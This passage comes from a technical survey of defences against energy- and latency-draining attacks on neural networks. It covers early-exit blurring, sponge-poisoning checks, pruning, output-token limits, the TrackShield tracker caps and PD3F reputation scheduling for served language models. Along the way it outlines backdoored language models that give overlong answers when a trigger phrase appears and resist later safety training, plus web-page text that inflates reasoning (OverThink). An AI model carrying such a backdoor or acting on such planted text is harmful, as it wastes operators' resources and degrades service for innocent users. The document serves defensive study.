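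The operator can obscure response times, but this gives up part of the saving that the attacker wants to destroy. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026), a paper on privacy leaks through early exits, tests two ways of doing this. One lets a confident input exit early only with probability *p*, and the other adds random dummy computation after the exit. Both made the privacy attack less accurate and the network slower.

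Take the earlier example of four blocks, in which pictures used 1.9 blocks on average. If *p* is 0.5 and a confident picture stays confident at later exits, the average becomes

$$0.5\times1.875+0.3\times2.75+0.2\times4\approx2.56\ \text{blocks}$$

Blurring the exits reduces the network's saving by almost a third, from 2.1 blocks per picture to 1.44, even when nobody attacks.

### Checking and repairing a model

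Before deployment, a buyer can measure a model's energy use or activation density on ordinary inputs and reject the model if the result exceeds a set limit. A contractor who knows the limit can poison the model just enough to pass, but the limit still restricts the damage. If a clean network would have an energy ratio of 0.75 and the buyer accepts up to 0.80, poisoning can raise energy use by at most about 7 per cent (0.80/0.75 − 1) on inputs like those in the test. Measuring each layer separately might reveal more, since some ReLU layers in the poisoned networks of Cinà and colleagues contained no zeros.

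Pruning removes weights or whole channels that contribute little to the output, which leaves less computation for an attacker to inflate. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports that pruning reduced the energy overhead of sponge poisoning from a factor of about 4 to about 1.3, with some loss of accuracy. The factor of 4 is hard to compare with the sponge poisoning results described earlier, where energy rose by a factor of at most 1.56. The pruning study presumably used different hardware or a different measure.

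The buyer can also fine-tune the model with the attacker's energy term reversed, so that training penalises dense activations. Cinà and colleagues conclude that this repair may be too expensive for most users. In their scenario, the victim outsourced the training because they could not afford it, and would now have to do some of it themselves. Suppose ten passes over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures were enough. Training on each picture takes roughly as much computation as three inferences, so the repair would be equivalent to 1.5 million inferences. If poisoning adds 22 per cent to the energy of each inference and the same hardware does both jobs, the repair would save more energy than it used after about 6.8 million pictures, a number that a busy service would reach but a small user might not.

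Hidden triggers are harder to defend against because these checks and repairs use inputs without the trigger. The backdoored language models of Gao and colleagues gave answers of normal length until a particular phrase appeared. A defender who knew that the phrase had three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would still have a trillion combinations to try. Fine-tuning on clean inputs provides little training signal to change how the model responds to the trigger. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the learned tendency not to end an answer can survive later safety training. A defender who controls the training data may still find the poisoned samples, but the buyer of a finished model usually can't look for them.

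### Cut-offs and token limits

A limit on computation works even if the defender cannot recognise an attack or tell where it came from. The simplest limit stops an inference after a set time or amount of energy, but an inference that would have finished late then returns no result. The Ultralytics detection software, for example, abandons the remaining pictures in a batch when the time runs out. If the third of 16 pictures is hostile and uses up the time, the software returns nothing for the remaining 13.

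Cut-offs suit systems in which an attack can use far more energy or time than normal inputs do. They are less useful for a classifier on a chip that skips computations with zeros, because ordinary pictures already use nearly as much energy as the worst ones. The operator of such a chip can plan for the energy it would use if it skipped nothing.

For text generators, the natural defence is a maximum number of output tokens, enforced by the serving program. Softer methods make long answers less likely but don't guarantee a maximum. The survey reports that asking for concise reasoning shortened answers by about 48 per cent, and that CoT-Valve, which adjusts the model's weights, cut reasoning on school maths problems from 741 to 225 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. However, an attacker can ask for long answers in the prompt. An output limit also doesn't restrict the computation needed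 to process the prompt, so the operator needs to limit input length as well.

### Where a cap has to sit

An admission cap limits the work that enters a step, while an emission cap limits the results that leave it. The two caps have very different effects on NMS. If an attacker makes a detector produce 8,000 non-overlapping candidates, for example, NMS compares every pair.

| Limit | Comparisons | Boxes returned |
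|---|---|---|
| None | 31,996,000 | 8,000 |
| 300 final detections, applied after NMS | 31,996,000 | 300 |
| 10 final detections, applied after NMS | 31,996,000 | 10 |
| NMS stops once it has kept 300 boxes | 2,354,850 | 300 |
| 1,000 candidates admitted to NMS | 499,500 | 1,000 |

Lowering the cap on final detections from 300 to 10, as in the EVADE tests, saves no comparisons, because the Ultralytics software doesn't stop when it reaches the cap. Gu and colleagues note that such a cap can save work if the program stops as soon as it is reached. Admitting only the 1,000 most confident candidates cuts the comparisons by a factor of 64. In text generation, capping the output also caps the computation, since the model runs one pass for every token it produces.

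Limiting how many boxes the detector returns reduces the tracker's work on each frame, but false objects can still accumulate in the tracker's memory. The SlowTrack attack therefore works even when the detector can return at most 500 boxes.

### Capping the tracker

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, put the caps inside the tracker. ByteTrack, the tracker they used, matches known objects to new boxes in three stages. TrackShield limits both sides in every stage, with caps set slightly above the 99th percentile for harmless video. In the main test, the caps admitted at most 24 objects and 20 boxes to the first stage, 4 and 19 to the second, and 2 and 4 to the third. The tracker therefore never compared more than

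$$24\times20+4\times19+2\times4=564\ \text{pairs}$$

per frame, whatever the attacker did. These caps are always on.

TrackShield also monitors six counts and ratios, such as the number of stored objects and the share that find a match. If they look unusual, it admits at most 15 new objects per frame. If they look unusual in three of the last five frames, it also deletes objects that meet at least two of three criteria: they are new, have few matches or have low confidence. It uses counts instead of running times because a time threshold would need adjusting for each device and could be triggered by a hot chip.

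The tests used the SlowTrack attack on the Jetson AGX Orin described earlier.

| Condition | Objects in memory | Tracking time | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, monitoring and deletion only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Attack, stage caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

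The caps alone were not enough, because predicting, sorting and storing hundreds of false objects also takes time. On the six video sequences where the attack worked, tracking under attack ran 22.9 to 26.9 times as fast with the full defence as with no defence.

In normal use, TrackShield adds about 1 millisecond per frame and lowers a standard accuracy score from 57.57 to 56.51. With a more sensitive alarm, the score falls to 17.43 because the defence keeps deleting every new object, including real ones.

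With the defence, the car gets its results on time during an attack, but they leave out almost all real objects. In a separate accuracy test with the default alarm, the defended tracker missed 12,047 of 12,075 real object positions, compared with 8,263 without the defence. It also removed nearly all of the 189,508 false positions. Gu and colleagues argue that a poor result delivered on time gives a backup system the chance to react. This helps only if the car has a backup that can recognise an almost empty output as a failure.

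The bound also covers only the matching. With BoT-SORT, a tracker that compares the appearance of objects, TrackShield reduced tracking time under attack from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds per frame. About 10.85 of the remaining seconds were spent analysing the boxes' appearance before they reached the caps. The researchers did not test an attack designed around TrackShield. Such an attack could not exceed the 564 pairs, but it might target the steps outside the caps.

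### Protecting a served language model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, combine a scheduler with a flexible token limit. After each request, the server compares its running time, GPU use, memory, and input and output lengths with those of earlier harmless requests. Users whose requests look abnormal lose reputation, and the scheduler serves users with a high reputation first. Reputation also determines how long an answer may become before the server intervenes:

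$$L_u=L_{\min}+\frac{S_u}{S_0}\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min})$$

*S<sub>u</sub>* is the user's reputation, *S*<sub>0</sub> is the starting value for new users, *L*<sub>max</sub> is the server's general output limit, and *L*<sub>min</sub> is twice the average answer length. If answers average 300 tokens and the general limit is 8,000, a user at half the starting reputation gets 4,300 tokens. Beyond that length, the server raises the probability of the EOS token, especially if the text repeats itself.

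The tests used six open models on local servers, with simulated users and three kinds of attack, including AutoDoS and poisoned models. In most scenarios, PD3F completed more than four times as many harmless requests per minute as a server that handles requests in order of arrival, and the gain reached nearly 500 per cent under AutoDoS. Serving users in turn achieves part of this gain. Across all requests under attack, PD3F was 2.8 times as fast as serving in turn on the 8-billion-weight Llama model, but about 1.3 times as fast on the 70-billion-weight one.

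The paper describes PD3F's performance without an attack as comparable to that of ordinary scheduling. This holds for five of the six models, where harmless requests ran between 5 per cent slower and 24 per cent faster with PD3F than when served in order of arrival. On the 70-billion-weight Llama, however, the same requests took 67 per cent longer, which is a large performance penalty for an operator who is rarely attacked.

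Reputation scores also depend on knowing who is responsible for an attack. The server learns that a request needs heavy computation only after running it, and a new account starts with a full score, so an attacker can keep opening accounts. If the text that causes the extra computation comes from a web page, as in OverThink, the innocent user who triggered the search loses reputation.

In the GateDrain simulations by Gu and colleagues, a limit per account failed to protect logged-in customers when the attacker spread the same number of cloud requests over more accounts. The limit reduced these customers' 99th-percentile delay from 1,736 to 252 milliseconds when the attacker used 25 accounts, but the delay stayed at 1,730 milliseconds with 250 accounts. Giving logged-in customers priority protected them in both cases. To protect other harmless users too, the researchers added a joint limit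 for everyone who was not logged in. The 99th-percentile delay for all harmless requests that the cloud accepted fell from 1,600 to 85 milliseconds, but the cloud then refused 52.1 per cent of the legitimate requests from users who were not logged in, up from 2.8 per cent. Those users got the small device's less accurate answer instead.

### Who pays for the limits

A cap does the most harm on crowded scenes, long answers and hard questions, because they need as much work as an attack. A limit of 1,000 candidates may make a detector miss pedestrians in a busy square, though it does no harm on an empty road. *TrackFlood* also tested a cap on the boxes that enter the tracker. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the cap that brought the pipeline back to 1.01 times its normal duration with the detector RT-DETR admitted only 42 per cent of the detections in harmless video.

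A road scene has a plausible maximum number of objects, but nobody knows in advance how much reasoning a question will need. In ReasoningBomb's tests, DeepSeek-R1 used roughly 20,000 tokens on average for both adversarial puzzles and competition maths problems. A limit of 10,000 tokens would roughly halve the tokens spent on the puzzles, but it would also cut off many of the maths answers before the model reached a result.
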